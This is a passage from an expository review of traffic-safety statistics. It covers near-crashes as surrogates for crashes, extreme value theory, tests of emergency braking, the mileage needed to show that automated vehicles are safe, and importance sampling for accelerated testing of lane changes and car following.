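| Single vehicle | 20 of 22 (91%) | 47 of 48 (98%) |

Part of this difference follows from the definition, since an event only counts as a near-crash if someone makes an evasive manoeuvre. Guo and colleagues held that this reaction decides the outcome, and used "cause" only for whatever created the danger, such as drowsiness or ice. With "cause" defined this way, they found no evidence that crashes and near-crashes have different causes. They also warned that a statistical test that finds no difference does not prove similarity, especially with so few crashes.

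### Do the frequencies move together?

Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes. Guo and colleagues fitted a regression based on the Poisson distribution to 234 drivers:

log(expected crashes) = −2.31 + 0.21 × near-crashes

In the model, each extra near-crash multiplies the expected number of crashes by e^0.21, or 1.23. The model predicts 0.10 crashes for a driver with no near-crashes, 0.28 for one with five and 0.81 for one with ten, but it has no term for how far each person drove. Someone who borrowed a study car for a single trip had little chance of either kind of event, so mileage probably explains part of the association. Traffic volume caused the same problem for the early conflict counts at junctions.

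A stricter test is whether the number of near-crashes per crash stays the same in different conditions. It did not vary significantly with the driver's sex or age, or with lighting or weather, but it did with traffic density, road alignment and road surface:

| Condition | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing traffic | 41 | 244 | 6 |
| Flow with some restrictions | 14 | 233 | 17 |
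| Stable but more restricted flow | 7 | 191 | 27 |
| Unstable flow | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Stoppages or forced flow | 3 | 29 | 10 |
| Straight, level road | 52 | 638 | 12 |
| Level curve | 13 | 99 | 7.6 |
| Curve on a slope | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Dry road | 51 | 654 | 13 |
| Wet road | 13 | 98 | 7.5 |
| Snow or ice | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |

Guo and colleagues suggest that bad conditions leave less room for error, so a mistake that a driver could correct on a dry road ends in a crash on ice. In moderately heavy traffic, cars get in each other's way more often, but drivers may also be more alert.

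They also reported that a straight line fitted the crash and near-crash counts almost perfectly for several factors, with an R² of 0.99 for road surface. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because most events happened on dry roads. The line runs from a cluster of small counts to one distant point, so it would fit well even if the ratios of near-crashes to crashes within the cluster were very different.

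Later data showed a larger variation with age. *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study* (Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) used a bigger release of the SHRP 2 data and counted near-crashes that the recorded driver had caused. Drivers aged 70 and over had 73 near-crashes and 23 crashes per million miles, while those aged 35 to 54 had 103 near-crashes and 4 crashes. Judged by near-crashes, the oldest drivers would look like the safest group, although they crashed about six times as often as the middle-aged. The middle-aged crash rate is based on only about 22 crashes, but even a large error in it would not reverse the comparison.

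For roads, the best evidence comes from phones and cars. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared police-reported crashes with hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto on about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 65,000 in Virginia. The hard-braking records were raw triggers, with no human review to remove false alarms, but stretches with more hard braking still had more crashes in both states, after adjustment for road type, number of lanes and ramps. One junction of two California freeways, where joining and leaving traffic cross within about 100 metres, had more than 80 crashes in ten years and a hard-braking rate over 70 times the state's freeway average.

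The association was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The regression coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the braking rate went with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. Hard-braking data can help a road agency decide where to look first, but a formula fitted in one state would give badly wrong crash numbers in the other. The braking data came from recent weeks and the crashes from the previous ten years, so the comparison mostly reflects lasting features such as road layout.

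### Why a constant ratio matters

Guo and colleagues used an invented example to show what a changing ratio does to a risk estimate. Suppose a study has 15 crashes and 150 baselines (samples of ordinary driving). It also has 45 near-crashes, which could divide in either of two ways:

| | Crashes | Near-crashes, constant ratio | Near-crashes, changing ratio | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 10 | 30 | 15 | 50 |
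| Not distracted | 5 | 15 | 30 | 100 |

If drivers were distracted in 10 crashes and attentive in 5, and distracted in 50 samples of ordinary driving and attentive in 100, the odds ratio for distraction is (10 ÷ 5) ÷ (50 ÷ 100) = 4. If there are also three near-crashes for every crash in both groups, the combined counts are 40 and 20, and the odds ratio is still 4 because both crash counts have been multiplied by the same number.

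The extra events make the estimate more precise. The standard error of the log odds ratio is the square root of the sum of 1 ÷ count over the four cells. Here it falls from 0.57 to 0.32, and the 95% confidence interval narrows from about 1.3–12 to 2.1–7.5.

In the changing-ratio column, there are 1.5 near-crashes per crash among distracted drivers and six among the others. Adding near-crashes to crashes gives counts of 25 and 35, and the odds ratio drops to 1.43, with an interval of 0.8 to 2.6. A researcher would conclude that distraction might be harmless, although the crashes alone show a fourfold risk.

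The real 100-Car data fell between these two cases:

| Risk factor | Odds ratio, 69 crashes only | Odds ratio, 830 crashes and near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.1 (3.9–12.9) | 4.3 (3.5–5.4) |
| Complex distracting task | 5.6 (2.2–14.0) | 4.3 (3.1–5.9) |
| Wet, snowy or icy road | 3.1 (1.8–5.3) | 1.6 (1.3–1.9) |
| Bad weather | 1.8 (0.9–3.6) | 1.1 (0.9–1.4) |
| Not full daylight | 1.4 (0.9–2.3) | 1.2 (1.0–1.4) |

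Adding near-crashes to crashes narrowed every confidence interval and lowered every estimate. The size of each drop depends on how many near-crashes each group had per crash. Drowsy drivers had 6.9 and other drivers had 12.1, so the odds ratio for drowsiness fell from 7.12 for crashes alone to 7.12 × (1 + 6.9) ÷ (1 + 12.1), or about 4.3, for both combined. Near-crashes make up 92% of the combined events, so the narrower interval mostly reflects the risk of a near-crash. For drowsiness, road surface and weather, the crash-only estimate lies outside the combined interval.

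Guo and colleagues concluded that estimates combining crashes and near-crashes are conservative: if a factor looks dangerous in the combined data, it raises crash risk at least that much. This held for all five factors they tested, but their traffic figures include an exception. Free-flowing traffic had 41 crashes among 285 combined events, while stable but more restricted traffic had 7 crashes among 198. Relative to free flow, the denser traffic looks about four times as risky in the combined data as it does in the crashes alone. Combined estimates are too low when a factor makes a dangerous moment more likely to end in a crash, and too high when it makes that less likely.

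### The case against near-crashes

The truck-safety researcher Ronald Knipling argued in *Naturalistic Driving Events* (2015) that safety-critical events do not belong in Heinrich's triangle. Every layer of crashes is defined by consequences, such as a death, an injury or a dented car, which do not depend on what a researcher decides to measure. Near-crashes and milder events are defined by manoeuvres, and researchers choose which manoeuvres to include and where to set the thresholds. One truck study added 1,118 lane drifts to 1,075 other events to capture more fatigue, but that mix was not based on real crashes. The fivefold gap between the near-crash rates of the 100-Car study and SHRP 2 supports Knipling's point about thresholds.

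Knipling also compared 915 events recorded in trucks with a nationally representative US sample of truck crashes that killed or injured someone:

| | Events recorded in trucks | Injury and fatal truck crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver made no avoidance manoeuvre | 1.5% | 43.8% |
| Truck hit, or would have hit, the vehicle ahead | 43.1% | 12.3% |
| Truck driver mainly responsible | 80.9% | 55.3% |
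| Truck driver asleep | 0.1% | 3.8% |

The result in the first row is almost inevitable, because software that searches for hard braking and swerving will rarely find a driver who does neither. The same bias can make tired truck drivers look safer. In a study of 3,270 truck events that Knipling cites, the risk of an event was 1.9 times as high when drivers were less fatigued. Another study found the lowest event rates just before dawn, when crashes caused by sleep are most common.

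Knipling disputes how Guo and colleagues treated missing reactions, arguing that a missing or faulty reaction is often itself the cause. Falling asleep, failing to notice a hazard and steering wrongly in response to one together accounted for about 65% of the known driver errors in the truck-crash sample and 63% in a similar national study of crashes in general. Both sides have a point, because they use "cause" in different senses. Near-crashes can show how often a danger arises, but they are a poor guide to what makes people fail to respond to it. That may be why the odds ratio for drowsiness fell so much when Guo and colleagues added near-crashes.

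Seacrist and colleagues found the same contrast in reactions in the SHRP 2 data, where the odds of an evasive manoeuvre were 61 times higher in near-crashes than in crashes. When distracted drivers did react, the time to collision (TTC) at the start of braking was longer in near-crashes than in crashes, although only 23 of these crashes had usable radar data. These findings suggest that some crashes are near-crashes in which the driver braked too late, while in others the driver never braked.

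Knipling and af Wåhlberg, in *The Heterogeneity Principle*, extended the criticism to types of crash. Single-vehicle events, including collisions with objects and parked cars, made up 54% of the 100-Car crashes but only 8% of the near-crashes. In a national sample of crashes, the main causes of single-vehicle and multi-vehicle crashes were negatively correlated (−0.35), so a dataset with the wrong mix of types would misrepresent the causes. They add that the mix of types also varies with severity. In SHRP 2, rear-end collisions made up 54% of the 98 most severe crashes but 12% of the 597 most minor, while road departures made up 12% of the most severe and 64% of the most minor.

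That last comparison also supports using near-crashes in place of crashes, because conflicts with a vehicle ahead or behind made up 59% of the 100-Car near-crashes, close to the rear-end share of severe SHRP 2 crashes. Minor crashes, which are mostly cars running off the road or over kerbs, resemble severe ones less in this respect. So the 69 crashes that Guo and colleagues used as their standard may not represent serious crashes well.

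Knipling accepts narrower comparisons, such as using hard braking in traffic to study collisions with the vehicle ahead. Matching the type of event helps, but the ratio of near-crashes to crashes still varies. In the 100-Car data, conflicts with a vehicle ahead included 42 near-crashes per crash on dry roads and fewer than 7 on other surfaces.

### Rating the severity of a near-crash

If only some near-crashes resemble crashes, researchers need a way to pick them out. Seacrist and colleagues calculated the steady braking that would have just avoided a rear-end crash:

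needed deceleration = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

A car closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 20 m ahead must brake at 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 m/s², or about 0.25 g, to avoid hitting it. This required braking measures how urgent the situation was when the driver began to brake, while peak braking also depends on how strongly the driver reacted. Drivers aged 70 and over had the highest average, 0.15, compared with 0.10 to 0.11 for younger groups. Seacrist and colleagues label these values in m/s², but 0.15 m/s² is far too gentle for a near-crash, so the unit is probably g.

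A formula for rear-end events does not cover conflicts such as a pedestrian stepping off a kerb. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024) therefore presents a four-level scale, from "critical" to "lower" severity, for reviewers working from SHRP 2 video. The reviewer estimates the closing speed and time to collision (TTC), then considers the type of conflict and can raise the level if the other road user is vulnerable or much heavier.

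Rating the severity of a near-crash is difficult because there is no damage or injury to measure, drivers often brake harder than they need to, and people disagree about what looks frightening. In a first trial with minimal guidance, three reviewers rated 76 near-crashes, and some of their ratings were two or more levels apart. Agreement improved after McClafferty and Walker added training and reference sheets for estimating speed and distance. They expect the most severe near-crashes to be the best substitutes for crashes. Researchers could test this by checking whether the ratio of critical near-crashes to crashes is more stable than the ratio of all near-crashes to crashes.

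### Extreme value theory: estimating crashes from the closest encounters

Extreme value theory takes a different route from near-crashes to crashes. It is the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events more extreme than any in the data, such as a flood higher than any on record. Applied to traffic, it uses how quickly encounters become rarer as they get closer, and it needs no crash records to fit the model. According to *NsBM-GAT* (2025), a paper on real-time crash prediction, Songchitruksa and Tarko developed the earliest concrete model of this kind for crashes. The calculation has five steps:

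1. **Choose a measure of closeness.** A common choice is the lowest TTC in each encounter with a minus sign in front, so that larger values are more dangerous. A TTC of 0.5 s becomes −0.5, and contact is 0.
2. **Select the extreme encounters.** The analyst either keeps the single worst value in each block of time (block maxima) or keeps every value beyond a threshold (peaks over threshold).
3. **Fit a distribution to the selected values.** The theory supplies a family of curves for each method.
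4. **Extend the curve to 0.** The part of the curve beyond 0 is the estimated probability of a crash.
5. **Scale up to a year.**

For block maxima, the block can be a natural unit of traffic. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) uses one cycle of the traffic lights. The fitted curve is the generalized extreme value distribution, where z is the worst value in a block:

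G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ) ÷ σ]^(−1/ξ))

The estimated chance of a crash in one block is 1 − G(0). The location μ sets the curve's position, the scale σ sets its spread, and the shape ξ sets how quickly its tail decays.

For peaks over threshold, let y be the amount by which an encounter passes the threshold. If the threshold is a TTC of 1.5 s, an encounter at 0.9 s has y = 0.6, and contact has y = 1.5. The fitted curve is the generalized Pareto distribution, and the chance that y exceeds a given value is:

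(1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Suppose cameras film a junction for 100 representative hours and record 400 encounters with a TTC under 1.5 s, and the fit gives σ = 0.35 and ξ = −0.2. The chance that any one of these encounters ends in a crash is (1 − 0.2 × 1.5 ÷ 0.35)^5, which is (1/7)^5, or 1 in 16,807. The expected number of crashes in 100 hours is 400 ÷ 16,807 = 0.024. A year has 8,760 hours, so the estimate is about 2.1 crashes a year.

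The answer depends heavily on ξ. The next table keeps everything else the same:

| Shape ξ | Chance that an encounter ends in contact | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 1 in 960 | 37 |
| −0.20 | 1 in 16,800 | 2.1 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With ξ = −0.25 the curve stops at a TTC of 0.1 s, so the probability of a crash is zero. These three curves are hard to tell apart with a sample of 400 encounters, because they differ mainly where there is little or no data.

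The threshold is another weak point. If it is too mild, ordinary encounters distort the fit, and if it is too strict, few encounters remain. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (2025) estimates the threshold as part of the model instead of leaving it to the analyst's judgement. At three junctions in Surrey, British Columbia, the estimated threshold changed from one traffic-light cycle to the next as traffic changed.

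*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) objects more broadly that the method needs strong assumptions about the shape of the tail, which are hard to check. Many encounters with a TTC under 1.5 s end safely, and researchers do not agree on which values signal real danger. The paper considers such measures reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk. The method also works only if crashes are the far end of the same range as close encounters, which is another form of the similar-causes condition. A driver who falls asleep in light traffic may crash without any conflict beforehand, and the curve would not describe that crash.

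In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested whether crash predictions matched real crashes at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They took the conflicts from simulated traffic because simulation, unlike filming, can also be used for junctions that have not been built yet. One simulator moved its vehicles by fixed rules, and the other used a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. Each simulated the weekday morning peak hour five times. Liu and colleagues fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to the lowest TTC values and compared the predictions with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023.

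Predictions from the machine-learning conflicts were in line with the real crash counts, while the rule-based conflicts gave no meaningful predictions. Liu and colleagues think this was probably because they had not calibrated the rule-based model to these junctions. Counting the machine-learning vehicles' simulated crashes also gave poor results. The simulator could apparently produce realistic close encounters but not realistic collisions.

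This is encouraging, but the test is lenient. A junction with six crashes in three years averages two a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 4.4 by the method Liu and colleagues used. Any prediction in that range would count as a match. The crash records also cover all hours, so the comparison depends on how one peak hour scales up to a year.

### Can recordings without crashes test emergency braking?

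Engineers also use crash data to design automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. They simulate the seconds before real crashes, add the AEB system and count how many crashes it would have prevented. Many countries lack detailed crash reconstructions, so Olleja, Bärgman and Lubbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, tried to generate simulated crashes from recordings of driving without crashes.

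Olleja and colleagues used highD, which has about 17 hours of drone video of ordinary traffic on German motorways, and a set of rear-end near-crashes from SHRP 2. In each recording, they found the moment when the vehicle ahead began to brake, then simulated the following car continuing at a constant speed, as if its driver were asleep, until it hit the vehicle ahead. This produced 378 crashes from highD and 131 from SHRP 2. They compared these with 134 reconstructed rear-end crashes on German motorways, each with at least a suspected injury.

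The made-up crashes happened at much lower impact speeds than the real ones, partly because most began with two cars travelling at similar speeds. The initial speed difference was 10 km/h or less in 89% of the highD cases and 75% of the SHRP 2 cases, but in only 13% of the real crashes. Many real crashes involved a fast car coming up behind a slow or stationary one. The time between the vehicle ahead braking and the collision was similar to that in the real crashes for the SHRP 2 cases, but substantially different for the highD cases.

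Olleja and colleagues then added two AEB systems to all the crashes. The simple one brakes when braking is about to become too late. The other waits until the driver could no longer steer comfortably around the vehicle ahead, which avoids some unnecessary braking but starts later. Dividing the crashes that remained by the original numbers gives these shares of crashes avoided:

| Source of crashes | Simple system | System that allows for steering |
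|---|---|---|
| Real German crashes | 84% | 75% |
| Made from SHRP 2 near-crashes | 91% | 85% |
| Made from highD ordinary driving | 97% | 89% |

The two systems rank in the same order in all three sources. Olleja and colleagues judged the SHRP 2 shares close enough to the real ones that engineers could supplement crash data with near-crashes when comparing systems. For estimating how many crashes would remain, the difference is larger, at 9% against 16% for the simple system. The SHRP 2 events came from American roads of all kinds, so some of the gap may come from where the data were collected rather than from the method. Olleja and colleagues concluded that roadside or drone recordings with only a few tens of hours of ordinary driving are unsuitable for judging such systems.

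Unlike crashes, near-crashes let engineers replay an event in which the driver avoided the collision and see whether the system would have braked anyway. The simple system braked in 28 of the 131 SHRP 2 near-crashes and in 4 of the 378 highD events, all 4 in very slow traffic. Olleja and colleagues counted every braking as a false alarm, although some of the near-crashes were dangerous enough that braking may have been justified.

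## How many miles a rare event takes, and importance sampling (2016–2017)

Surrogate measures can help rank roads or risk factors, but measuring a crash rate requires observing crashes, which takes a great many miles. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. For deaths, the distances ranged from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. In the same year, a University of Michigan team applied importance sampling, a statistical technique for rare events, to simulated vehicle tests. This made the tests hundreds to more than 100,000 times shorter, but only for brief encounters between two vehicles.

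Google's test fleet drove too few miles for a useful comparison of its death rate with that of human drivers. Between 2009 and 2015 it drove about 1.3 million miles in automated mode and had 11 crashes, two with injuries and none with a death. At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 0.014 deaths over that distance. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would probably have had no deaths either.

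### Driving without a death

Suppose a fleet has a true death rate of R per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − R, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − R)^n. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below R, the fleet must drive so far that vehicles with a rate of R would have had only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

(1 − R)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − R). When R is tiny, ln(1 − R) is almost exactly −R, so:

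n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ R

For 95% confidence, dividing −ln(0.05), or 2.996, by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. These cars would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles.

The required mileage depends heavily on the confidence level. The fleet needs 422 million miles at 99% confidence and 64 million at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components. The requirement also rises as roads become safer. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports that NHTSA put the death rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 per 100 million miles, which raises the 95% figure to 294 million.

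These distances are minimums because they assume that nobody dies. If one person dies, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim at the 2013 rate. Even that distance supports only the claim that the vehicles are no worse than human drivers.

### Measuring the rate itself

A clean record sets a ceiling on the death rate without showing what the rate is. Estimating it means counting x deaths over n miles and dividing. As with the 100-Car counts, the standard error of x is about √x, so the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × √x ÷ n on either side of the estimate x ÷ n. Half the interval divided by the estimate is the relative half-width, the usual measure of how precise a crash rate is:

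relative half-width = 1.96 ÷ √x

For an estimate within 20%, x must be (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles, about 400 years of driving for the 100 cars. The formula for the relative half-width does not include mileage, so any event must occur 96 times for this precision, and the miles needed depend only on how often it happens.

Less severe events require far fewer test miles because they happen more often. Kalra and Paddock used rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles. The first calculation then gives 2.996 ÷ 0.00000077, or 3.9 million miles, for injuries, and 2.996 ÷ 0.0000019, or 1.6 million miles, for crashes. The 100 cars would need about two months to drive the injury distance and one month to drive the crash distance.

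| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events and 95% confidence | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

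The last row includes a chance of success because a safer fleet can still fail the test through bad luck. If vehicles were 20% safer than human drivers, a 5-billion-mile test would have only an even chance of showing that they were safer. Smaller differences take more miles to detect, and if the vehicles were only 5% safer, the test would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known, which makes the test look easier than it is. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and police miss many minor crashes. Including unreported crashes raises the estimated crash rate to 382 per 100 million miles, which halves the failure-free distance for crashes to about 0.8 million miles. Vehicles also change, and Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and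 adversarial environment* that a new configuration may require a completely new round of testing.

One objection is that the calculation assumes nothing is known about the car beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list by a co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock, calls this unrealistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that give some prior confidence in it. The reply instead estimates how much accident-free driving adds to that confidence. This can reduce the mileage needed, but according to the post, strong claims remain hard to prove and the result depends heavily on the initial confidence.

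Driverless fleets have since driven enough miles to test the rates of some less serious events, but a developer needs evidence before its vehicles carry passengers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods, including simulation and accelerated testing.

### Why ordinary simulation is also slow

Naturalistic driving data make it possible to simulate traffic with realistic probabilities. In the simplest approach, called crude Monte Carlo, a computer picks each driver's behaviour at random according to the recorded frequencies, simulates the encounter and counts crashes. This is cheaper than road testing, but crashes are as rare in the simulation as on the road.

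Let p be the chance that one run ends in a crash. The number of runs needed is:

n = (z ÷ relative half-width)² × (1 − p) ÷ p

At 90% confidence, z is 1.645. With a relative half-width of 30%, the first part is (1.645 ÷ 0.3)², or about 30. For a rare event the second part is almost exactly 1 ÷ p, so the simulation must run until it has produced about 30 crashes. If a crash happens once in a million runs, that takes about 30 million runs.

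Bai, Dieker and Lam note that an estimate of a rare event's probability is meaningful only if its error is small relative to that probability. An error of one in a million would be excellent for the chance of rain but useless for a crash rate of one in a million, because the error would be as large as the rate itself.

Engineers had two quicker ways to test a vehicle, but neither gives a crash rate. They could run a fixed set of scenarios, as the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP does for emergency braking, but developers can tune a vehicle to scenarios they know in advance. They could also search for the worst thing another driver might do. This exposes weaknesses in the vehicle, but the worst case may be too improbable to matter much on real roads.

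### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations common in the test and then corrects the results to account for this. Pollsters do something similar when they interview extra people from a small group and then give each of those answers less weight.

Write P(x) for the probability of a particular run x in natural traffic. A run is everything that the simulation draws at random, such as the gap and speed of a car that cuts in. Write q(x) for the probability of the same run in the altered test, and c(x) for the chance that the run ends in a crash. The natural crash rate is the sum of P(x) × c(x) over all possible runs. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

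crash rate = sum of P(x) × c(x) = sum of q(x) × [P(x) ÷ q(x)] × c(x)

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from the altered test, in which each crash counts as its likelihood weight, P(x) ÷ q(x), instead of 1. A run that the test makes 50 times as common as in natural traffic has a weight of 1/50. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test would approach the true rate.

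Importance sampling requires q to be above zero for every run that is possible in natural traffic and could end in a crash, a condition Feng and colleagues also give. If the test never includes some kind of crash, no weight can make the estimate account for it.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and 1 of every 100 such cut-ins causes a crash. The altered test makes the cut-in happen in 1 of every 10 runs and changes nothing else, so each run with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.001.

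| | Natural traffic | Altered test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a dangerous cut-in | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Cut-ins that cause a crash | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Runs that end in a crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.001 |
| Estimated crash rate | 1 per million runs | 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 per million runs |
| Runs needed for a 30% relative half-width at 90% confidence | about 30 million | about 30,000 |

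Both tests need about 30 crashes, but the altered test produces them a thousand times as often. Runs without a cut-in have a weight of 0.9999 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11, but add nothing to the estimate because they never crash in this example.

The method can go wrong if runs without a cut-in also crash, say once in 10 million runs, for a reason the test designer did not think of. The true rate in the example would then be 1.1 crashes per million runs instead of 1.0. An altered test of 30,000 runs includes 27,000 without a cut-in, so it has about a 0.3% chance of containing one of the unexpected crashes. Nearly every such test would give an estimate close to 1.0 and look precise. In the rare test that did include an unexpected crash, its weight of 1.11 would add 37 per million to the estimate. The method is still unbiased, because the rare huge overestimates balance the many slight underestimates, but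 nobody runs the test often enough for these errors to average out.

So the weights must not vary too much among the crashes. Ideally, the altered test would contain only runs that crash, in the same proportions as in natural traffic. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the crash rate, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this test without already knowing the crash rate, but designers can try to approximate it.

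### Accelerated tests of lane changes

Zhao, Lam and colleagues believed their 2016 paper, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, was the first to use these techniques to create safety tests for automated vehicles. They studied a slower car moving into the lane just ahead of the vehicle under test.

The data came from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a University of Michigan project that recorded the everyday driving of 2,842 vehicles in Ann Arbor. Ninety-eight of the cars had a camera system that measured the distance to other vehicles and to the lane markings. These cars recorded 403,581 lane changes by other vehicles over about 1.3 million miles. Zhao and colleagues used the roughly 173,600 in which the gap was closing, or one every 7.64 miles.

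They described each lane change by three numbers, taken as the other car crossed the lane marking: its speed, the gap to the car behind and the time to collision (TTC). For the gap and the TTC they worked with 1 ÷ gap and 1 ÷ TTC, which places the dangerous cases in the long upper tail of each distribution. They drew speeds directly from the recorded frequencies and fitted smooth curves to the other two:

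- **1 ÷ gap** followed a Pareto distribution, whose tail shrinks slowly. Zhao and colleagues chose it after comparing 17 types of curve, and speed made little difference to its shape.
- **1 ÷ TTC** followed an exponential distribution, whose tail shrinks faster. Its average fell as speed rose, so cut-ins at high speed tended to have a longer TTC.

At a given speed, the gap had very little effect on the time to collision, so the simulation could draw the two independently. It also assumed that the car cutting in kept a constant speed.

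The vehicle under test was a computer model with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance behind the car ahead, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) modelled on a 2011 Volvo's. Zhao and colleagues looked at crashes, injuries and conflicts. A crash meant that the gap fell to zero. A formula based on the closing speed gave the chance that a crash caused at least a moderate injury. A conflict meant that the vehicle under test came within 30 feet of the car ahead, which is looser than the older definition based on a collision course.

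To find good altered distributions, they used exponential curves for both quantities, so they only had to choose the averages. An iterative search called the cross-entropy method chose them, separately for low, medium and high speeds:

1. Simulate a batch of lane changes with the current altered curves.
2. Keep the runs that produced the event of interest, and give each one its likelihood weight.
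3. Set the new average of each curve to the weighted average of the values in those runs.
4. Repeat with the new curves.

Each batch had 100 lane changes for conflicts and 500 for crashes. A batch with no events gives the search no useful information, so the search has to begin with curves that already make events fairly likely.

For conflicts, the search made short gaps much more common and barely changed the TTC, because the definition of a conflict depends on distance. For crashes, it shortened the TTC and barely changed the gap, because the AEB system reacts to the TTC.

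Zhao and colleagues then ran the natural and the altered simulations until the 80% confidence interval for each estimate had a half-width of 20% of the estimate. The two sets of estimates agreed. The table compares the miles driven in each type of simulation.

| Event | Natural traffic | Altered test | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
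| Injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of these speed-ups. For conflicts, it cut the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from leaving out the driving between lane changes. The natural total includes 7.64 miles for every lane change, while a run in the altered test covers about 240 feet. Leaving out this driving is legitimate because it cannot produce a cut-in crash, but a crude simulation of lane changes alone would omit the same miles.

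The agreement between the two simulations shows that the weights were correct, but not that the crash rate would hold on real roads, because both simulations drew from the same fitted curves. The result depends on the tails of those curves, where few lane changes were recorded. Extreme value theory has the same weakness. According to *Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Deep-Learning-Based Heterogeneous Driver Models*, Huang and colleagues later proposed a piecewise model to fit the tails more accurately.

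The altered test replaces the Pareto curve with an exponential one, whose tail shrinks faster, so the test can produce extremely short gaps less often than natural traffic would. Runs with such gaps then have large weights, like the unexpected crashes in the cut-in example. This mattered little here, since the two simulations agreed, but it could matter for a vehicle that crashes mainly at very short gaps.

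### Car following: a new random draw at every step

A lane change needs only one set of random draws, at the moment the car crosses the marking. Following another car is harder to simulate because the driver ahead can speed up or slow down at any time. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016) used 163,332 stretches of car following from the same Ann Arbor data, each longer than 50 seconds. The researchers modelled the lead car's acceleration in up to 119 steps of 0.3 seconds per run, with each value depending on the previous acceleration, the current speed and a random change.

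As a baseline, they first replaced the bell-shaped distribution of the random change by a flat one with the same centre, so that large changes became as likely as small ones. The estimated crash rate had still not settled after a million runs. The leading car sped up and slowed down more sharply, but the changes largely cancelled out and the vehicle behind could follow without difficulty.

The weights were also very unstable. The weight of a run is the product of its weights at every step, and for this flat distribution the average squared weight grows by a factor of about 1.7 per step, reaching about 190 after 10 steps and about 10^27 after 119. An estimate that uses these weights depends almost entirely on a handful of runs.

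Their better method pushed the leading car towards a crash deliberately:

1. Choose a step at which the crash should happen.
2. Calculate the most probable sequence of random changes that would cause a crash at that step, within the physical limits of both vehicles.
3. Shift the average acceleration at each step to match that sequence, and keep the natural random variation around it.
4. Choose a new crash step at random for each run, since real crashes can happen at any time, and calculate the weight by averaging over all the possible choices.

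| Event | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in the altered test | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 430 million | 3,840 | 112,000 |
| Injury | 420 million | 3,100 | 135,000 |
| Conflict | 1.07 million | 3,260 | 328 |

The precision was the same as in the lane-change tests. Here the whole speed-up came from importance sampling, because every run in both simulations was a stretch of car following. The altered test needed roughly the same number of runs for all three events, so the speed-up was largest for the event that was rarest in natural driving.

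The altered runs also showed a pattern missing from the standard tests. The leading car speeds up and opens a gap, the vehicle under test accelerates to close it, and the leading car then brakes hard. Zhao and colleagues suggested that government certification could include some of these manoeuvres.

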